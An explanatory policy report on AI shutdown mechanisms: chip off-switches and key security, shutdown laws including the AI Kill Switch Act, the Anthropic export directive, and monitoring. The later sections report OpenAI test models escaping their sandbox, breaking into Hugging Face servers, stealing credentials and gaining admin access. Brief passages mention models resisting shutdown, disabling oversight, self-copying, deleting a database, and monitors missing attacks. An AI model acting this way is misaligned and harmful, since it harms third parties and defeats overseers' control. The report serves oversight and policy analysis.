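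Nvidia's argument is strongest against a mechanism that is secret or accepts an "off" command. Petrie's design has neither feature. FlexHEG's designers want to publish the whole design so that anyone can audit it. The proposals concern advanced data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and would not affect a scanner or car with an ordinary processor. But hospitals and airports increasingly depend on services that run in data centres, so an off-switch in those chips could still affect them.

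Clipper is an imperfect comparison, because it was designed to give the government access to private conversations, while a licensing key can only approve further use and cannot decrypt anything. Clipper's planners had also split each key between two government agencies, but this did not by itself win the public's trust. The best-known technical flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T described in 1994, let users keep the encryption while avoiding government access. Similarly, a smuggler who bypassed a chip's off-switch could keep using the chip.

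Nvidia already holds the key used to sign the firmware its chips accept. Petrie points out that a thief with that key could make altered firmware look genuine. The thief would still have to install the firmware on each chip, which makes a sudden worldwide attack difficult. Under a licensing system, by contrast, chips everywhere would stop if their licences ran out, without anyone having to access them.

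Congress has moved towards Nvidia's position. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Chip Security Act as introduced would have had the Commerce Department assess extra mechanisms, including a kill switch. By March 2026, the House version included the clause that keeps the act from requiring one, as FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) noted. Nvidia has since built Sentry, which a news headline called a hardware "kill switch", but it is for AI agents. It can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*).

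### Stolen keys, lost keys and mistaken shutdowns

Supporters of off-switches can answer the security objection in two ways. Public-key signatures let a chip check licences without holding a secret that an attacker could extract and use to forge them. The chip could also require signatures from several key holders, so that one stolen key or corrupt official would not be enough.

The first answer applies to Petrie's main design but not to every variant. Petrie also suggests adding blocks that use other methods, in case quantum computers become able to break today's public-key signatures. Some of those blocks would store secrets, but each could store a different one, so extracting the secret from one block would not unlock the rest.

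If thieves obtained the authoriser's private key, they could disable the off-switch by issuing unlimited licences, but they could not use the key to turn off anyone's chips. The damage would be hard to undo, because the public key is part of the circuit and the manufacturer cannot replace it in chips already sold. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches, which would limit the damage to one batch.

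Losing the key would be much worse for owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Keeping backups in several places makes this less likely but gives attackers more copies to steal.

Requiring several signatures on a licence helps less than it seems to, because chips that need a licence stop when too few key holders sign. If there are *n* holders and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge one, but every chip stops if *n* − *k* + 1 holders lose their keys or refuse to sign.

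| Key holders | Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Lost or withheld keys that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Requiring three signatures out of five protects against both dangers better than a single key does. Requiring all five gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one holder shut everything down by refusing to sign. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments could reduce any one party's control over the off-switch. A majority rule would do that, but a unanimity rule would give each government its own off-switch. FlexHEG's compulsory updates raise the same problem if several states have to sign them, because a dispute that outlasted the update interval would stop the chips. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, partly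 because nobody has settled what should happen when a key holder does not respond.

A mass shutdown could also happen by mistake, through a software fault at the licensing service or an error in its list of approved owners. Owners would have some protection because their chips could keep running on their unused allowance. If each chip gets a week's licence and renewal dates are spread evenly, about half the chips will still be running three and a half days after the service fails. Longer licences would give engineers more time to fix the fault, but would let a dangerous model run longer in a real emergency.

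A power cut would remove that protection, because in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip powers on. A data centre that lost electricity while the licensing service was down could not restart. Even with the service working, a site with 100,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signed licences before every block could run again. Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers as a backup if the network fails, but these would not help if the licensing service itself failed.

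Slowing chips down would do less damage than stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, criticise full shutdown as all-or-nothing and propose restricting a chip's access to its own memory instead. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, longer delays in one shared store of data cut the performance of a calculation typical of text generation by 80%. The simulated chips settled at a new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. After a mistaken order to throttle, a hospital's AI service might run at a fifth of its normal speed instead of failing. But a smuggler could also keep using throttled chips, and five of them would do roughly the work of one chip at full speed.

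## Laws that require developers to be able to shut a model down

A government can also require the company that runs a model to be able to stop it, without regulating chips. Politicians and journalists call almost any such law a "kill switch". In Daily Bruin's *The need for an AI kill switch is dire* (2026), the law lecturer Alex Alben lists four measures that could serve as one: restricting public access to a closed model, recalling AI agents, halting development and cutting off power at the hardware. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a company would disable or slow several technical processes rather than flip a physical switch. Wintermeier, in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, objects that the metaphor hides how the models work.

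### Three duties with one name

Shutdown laws can require a developer to be able to stop a model, to have a plan for when it would stop one, or to obey a government order to stop one. None of these duties guarantees the others. A company that can turn off its servers quickly may never have decided what would justify doing so, and a government order has no effect if the company cannot carry it out.

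In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. The commitments do not require any technical means of stopping a model already in use, though news reports called the promise a kill switch.

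Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, such as sorting job applicants or helping to run a power supply. The overseers usually work for the organisation that uses the system, and the button stops the system only at that organisation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such uses from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

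Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but it does not oblige the developer of a general-purpose model to be able to turn it off for everyone. Under Article 93, the Commission can order such a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

### SB 1047 and the fears of open-weight developers

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined the first two duties. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and had to describe in a written safety protocol the conditions under which it would do so. Cloud companies had to be able to shut down the machines used by any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

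The bill's early text defined a full shutdown as covering all copies of a model and all models derived from it, and did not clearly limit this to computers the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could not comply because it had no control over other people's copies. Developers of open-weight models feared that the bill would effectively ban them from publishing weights, or force them to add a way to disable other people's copies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete.

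By then Wiener had already amended the clause. In the final bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and turning off the copies and derived models that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights would have had to turn off only its own copies. Another amendment made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result.

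These changes resolved the objection about shutdown, but a developer still had to take reasonable care that its model, including versions other people had modified, did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Companies that published weights worried that a court would hold them responsible for modifications they could neither see nor prevent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown clause. But on 18 September 2026 he issued an executive order that, according to the Daily Bruin, advances the creation of a kill switch for the most advanced models.

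### What Montana's act requires

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, mainly limits the government. Any state restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

Montana's act does not require a kill switch for AI that controls critical infrastructure, although some news coverage reported that it did. The bill as introduced would have required whoever deployed such a system to be able to disable it and return the facility to human control, but the legislature removed that duty before passing the bill. The final text requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The policy may include a way to switch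 the system off. A Montana official who wanted to order a shutdown would have to meet the act's strict test for restrictions on computing.

| Measure | Ability to stop | Plan for when to stop | Government order to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Not required | Yes, with thresholds each company sets | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, for people overseeing high-risk systems (Article 14) | Not required by Article 14 | Yes, for general-purpose models (Article 93) | Law |
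| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Yes, for copies the developer controls | Yes, in a written protocol | None, though the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction | Vetoed |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | Removed from the final text | Only a general risk-management policy | None | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Yes | No written plan required | Yes | Bill |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

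The last bill in the table would give the US government explicit power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the system through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

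The bill covers systems above its $100 million compute threshold and companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate such a system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, the required $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

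Read literally, the revenue test would leave out the newest models. A model released in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so the duties would begin in January 2028 at the earliest, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The Secretary could avoid this by using the yearly update of the definitions to treat a family of models as one system.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require each covered company to be able to:

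- stop the system from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, but would not have to adopt it. A company might slow the system down, give it less computing power or disable one of its abilities before suspending it or shutting it down. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies could have to comply three months before they had any official advice on how to do it.

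#### Incidents, orders and fines

The Secretary could order a company to act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
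- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The four examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour.

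A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, keep the weights and activity records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

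The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in each case after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that only just meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a while. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

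### Four cases

Suppose a company offers a hosted model that took $300 million of computing power and earned $4 billion last year. An agent built on the model, working in a power company's control room, keeps running after an operator tells it to stop and hides this from the monitoring software. The bill clearly applies, but the developer has 15 days to report the incident, so the Secretary may not hear of it for two weeks unless someone else reports it first. That is slow for an emergency law, and Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow only seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Once the Secretary orders a suspension, the model could be offline for a week before the company gets an answer to its request for reconsideration.

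An unreleased model in an internal test falls outside the bill for three reasons. The company does not offer it to anyone, it has earned no revenue, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill would still exclude an unreleased model because it is not offered to anyone and has earned no revenue. For the same two reasons, the bill would exclude a model that a company uses only for its own programming or research.

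Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable. Testers try to make models misbehave so that developers can fix them, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time might test less. But the bill could exclude contained tests and still cover models that escape from them.

Most start-ups would be exempt. One that spent $150 million on computing power and earned $200 million would meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, so it would be exempt however dangerous its model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith reads the bill as aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them, with few reaching $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds a product on a larger company's model would also be exempt, but an order against the larger company, which would be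 covered, could take the start-up's product offline. The start-up would get a warning if practicable, and only the company that received the order could ask the Secretary to reconsider it.

In the fourth case, a developer has published a model's weights and thousands of people run it on their own machines. Those users would not have to be able to shut the model down, because they do not sell access to it. A developer that only published the weights would probably be exempt too, since it does not run the copies or earn $500 million from them. A cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting the model would have to be able to shut down the copies it ran.

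The bill is hard to apply to a company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from a hosted version. The company would have to be able to end "user access" to the system and shut it down, and the bill does not limit this requirement to copies the company controls. SB 1047 had the same problem before Wiener amended it. The Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, and could use those updates to exempt such a company or to press it not to publish. Lieu appears to be thinking mainly of closed models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) argues that the bill is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies.

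### Why supporters want a legal duty

Developers of hosted models can already turn off their own servers, but the bill's supporters say no law requires them to keep that ability as their systems become more complicated and act more independently. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

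Supporters also want a procedure in place before an emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, calls export controls a blunt trade instrument with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a complete shutdown. The argument for a better procedure is sound, but the bill might not have applied in that case. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round one model's safeguards. Finding a weakness is not a covered incident under the bill, and the Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident had occurred. The bill also would not stop a future administration from using export controls again.

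Lieu compares the AI Kill Switch Act with the powers of agencies that take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. Those agencies can often act on evidence of a danger before anyone is hurt. The bill is narrower in that it requires an incident first, although three of the four kinds of incident need not involve injury or damage.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers and be able to sell them for riskier work. Bhargava offered some independent support for this, telling TechTarget that companies are already asking AI suppliers for the ability to intervene because they cannot unplug software that runs on someone else's computers. If customers demand this ability anyway, a legal duty to provide it will add less to developers' costs but also change their behaviour less.

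The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, the first of the three duties. They give no figure for how many voters support letting the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use it, which is the more controversial part of the bill.

### Objections and replies

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The bill names the decision-maker, but its definition of lost control leaves unclear when a shutdown would be justified. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a login problem. Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database, so the Secretary could call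 it the pursuit of an unintended goal. A costly software accident at one company might then justify an order against a model that millions of people use.

The requirement that an order be proportionate gives some protection, and a broad definition lets the government respond to failures nobody predicted. But the Secretary would have little scope to clarify the definition. Roll Call reported that CISA would set rules on which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text calls for updates only to the definitions of covered companies and covered systems. Congress could fix this by setting a minimum level of harm, or of credible danger, for all four kinds of incident.

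A second objection is that the bill gives one official too much power. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and rule on the first appeal. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. Orders would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no procedure for lifting them. The Secretary would not have to try milder measures before ordering a shutdown, although Lieu describes it as a last resort.

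Supporters can reply that the bill adds safeguards to a power the executive has already found a way to use. Under the bill, a company could go to court, Congress would get a report, and any order would have to match the seriousness of the incident. Court review would protect a company less the longer it took, since a company could lose many of its customers during a few weeks offline. If each order expired after a short time unless a judge approved its renewal, the government could act at once but could not keep a model offline for long on its own authority.

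Other critics worry about how a shutdown would affect users. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would not solve the problem its supporters fear and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. A hospital or an electricity company that depends on a model could lose it with almost no warning. The piece favors rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

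The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to infrastructure and the possible use of backups when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but it does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders. SB 1047 was stricter because it would have required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure whenever they carried out a shutdown.

The bill poses less of a security risk than a switch built into every chip. The department would send its order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, so the bill does not require the government to hold a remote control that hackers could steal. A company might still create a weakness by building a single command that stops everything, and it would have to protect that command as carefully as the weights. Bhargava also expects opposition over cost, since existing systems may lack the required functions and adding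 them is "not a simple task".

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that a kill switch for AI would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). That is a reason not to rely on shutdown alone, but it does not count against having the ability while it still works.

### Prospects in Congress

A separate kill-switch bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, failed to pass the Senate under a fast-track procedure in September 2026. The procedure requires unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul questioned whether every search engine and drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch, according to The News International. Lieu's bill largely avoids that problem through its compute and revenue tests. The UK government rejected calls for a kill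 switch, also in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027.

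Its chances may be better then, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will chair their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reported on 8 December that Lieu expects more hearings and votes on AI and plans to release a separate bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year. That bill would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would bar states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stronger laws, but had not published a new text by late November.

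## What a shutdown order reaches in practice

The US government has taken two advanced AI models offline without a shutdown law. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, which withdrew both models within hours. A month later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took eight days to notice. Developers can switch off a hosted model quickly, but only after someone has identified the model causing harm.

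### Why Anthropic disabled its models for everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they were. It also applied to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,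 so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models online.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to the Amazon report on Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness that exposed minor, known flaws.

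Anthropic later gave the same task to at least eight other models, and all of them could write the exploit code. One was China's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But if the tests are right, attackers could still use other models for almost everything the order blocked.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, 9to5Mac reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Most users had been without the models for almost 19 days.

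### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. These letters take effect without public consultation. Officials have often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

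Export rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to France. The department's power over foreign users in the US therefore depends on what, if anything, a hosted model releases to them. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

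The model's answers might also be controlled, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled product. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks could qualify. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

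That leaves access to the running model, which is what the directive restricted. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service, which counts against calling this access an export. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

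The government's best reply is that users can acquire some of a hosted model's ability through distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. This comparison is good for a user who asks a few questions a day, but weaker for a company that collects millions of answers to train a rival model.

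Another legal weakness was that the letter applied to foreigners from every country, while the rule it cited was about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that the department's reading could extend to any company that offers AI through the cloud. It would also be hard to explain why using a model remotely is an export when using a chip remotely is not. The government lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, without resolving the question.

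### Voluntary review and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the government uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". It then asks the developer for up to 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners receive it.

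Participation under the executive order is voluntary. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), White House officials pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing or new statute.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned a general launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

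The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that officials had described the framework to leading AI companies at the White House and that it would exclude open models. Two months later, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

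Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and makes the argument most fully in an earlier essay, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. After the action against Anthropic, every developer knows what might happen if it refuses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the system in similar terms in June, on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

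Conner's essay proposes that Congress give the president an emergency power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The argument that this is licensing rests mainly on two cases. The directive against Anthropic came out of a dispute over one model's safeguards, before the framework existed, and OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request. But OpenAI's main rival had lost two models overnight two weeks before OpenAI agreed to delay its launch, so its consent is weak evidence that companies feel free to refuse. The system is worse for developers than ordinary licensing in one respect, because a licence applicant can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

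### The July incident at Hugging Face

The June directive concerned a model with a known owner and location, but in July Hugging Face faced an attacker it could not identify.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to find the limits of the models' abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet, where they looked for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

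The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained internal datasets and credentials. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

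| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the test runs |
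| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Without knowing whose model was responsible, it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. The models meanwhile remained active inside OpenAI's network until the company began stopping the tests on 19 July. According to an update to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the company then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

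A shutdown order could not have helped Hugging Face much before 20 July, because nobody knew which company should receive it. OpenAI could have acted earlier on its own. Its staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the managers who dealt with the crash in July did not understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI had also not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

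### What an order can and cannot stop

An order to a developer has to affect copies of the model in several places, along with whatever the model's agents have done elsewhere.

| Target | Who can act | What the order achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own servers | The developer | Stops the model, within hours in the June case |
| Copies at cloud partners | The developer and the cloud company | Stops the model once both have acted |
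| Agents in other systems | The developer, then the owner of each system | Prevents new decisions by the model but does not undo earlier ones |
| Stolen weights | Police, or a cloud company if the thief rents its machines | Nothing by itself |
| Downloaded copies | Each person or company that runs one | Nothing, except for copies the developer runs |

A shutdown order is easiest to carry out on the provider's own servers, as long as its staff control them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece against kill switches describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords and locked its operators out. This has not happened at any major developer, but OpenAI's models did gain administrator access to a cluster, and models in some tests have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A developer therefore needs a way to shut down the machines without relying on software the model can reach.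 For example, staff at the data centre could turn off the power.

Anthropic's customers can also use its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the controls ended, Anthropic gave a date for restoring the models on its own services, but for those three companies it could promise only "as quickly as possible". If switching the models off takes similar coordination, an emergency order should go to the cloud companies as well as the developer.

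An agent consists of a model that makes decisions and software that carries them out. If the developer stops a hosted model, the agent can't make new decisions, wherever its software is running. But programs the agent has started may keep running, and passwords it has stolen will still work. Hugging Face had to find and remove these traces itself. Organisations can limit the damage by controlling what agents can use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that cuts an agent off from the resources it needs.

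Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. They also lose control if someone steals the weights, and would if an AI agent copied its own weights to outside machines. A shutdown order is therefore most useful before a person or an AI has taken a copy.

### People who depend on the model

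Anthropic said its withdrawn model was available to hundreds of millions of people. Most could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Switching was harder for companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products, because a new model may answer the same instruction differently, so they would have to test everything again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But checking every user's nationality would mean collecting passports or similar records from millions of people, most of whom pose no risk.

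Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes. The simplest fallback is an older model from the same company. That would have worked in June, but it would fail if an order covered all of the company's models or if the company's service broke down. A model from a second provider would protect the hospital against both, if hospital staff had tested it in advance. A model on the hospital's own computers would keep working even without an internet connection, though it might be less capable.

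During the attack, Hugging Face staff asked leading hosted models to analyse the attacker's actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Using AI, it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an emergency. A broad shutdown of hosted models would likewise cut off every defender who relied on them.

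### Acting too late or by mistake

Anthropic took only hours to carry out the order in June, but OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in in July. Faster shutdown procedures would save little time in a case like OpenAI's unless monitoring also improved.

That is difficult even for companies that are trying. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The simulated attacks were designed for the test, so the monitoring may do better against ordinary misbehaviour.

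OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. This makes sense for an internal test, where a false alarm wastes some research time, but for a model with hundreds of millions of users, each false alarm would cause an outage.

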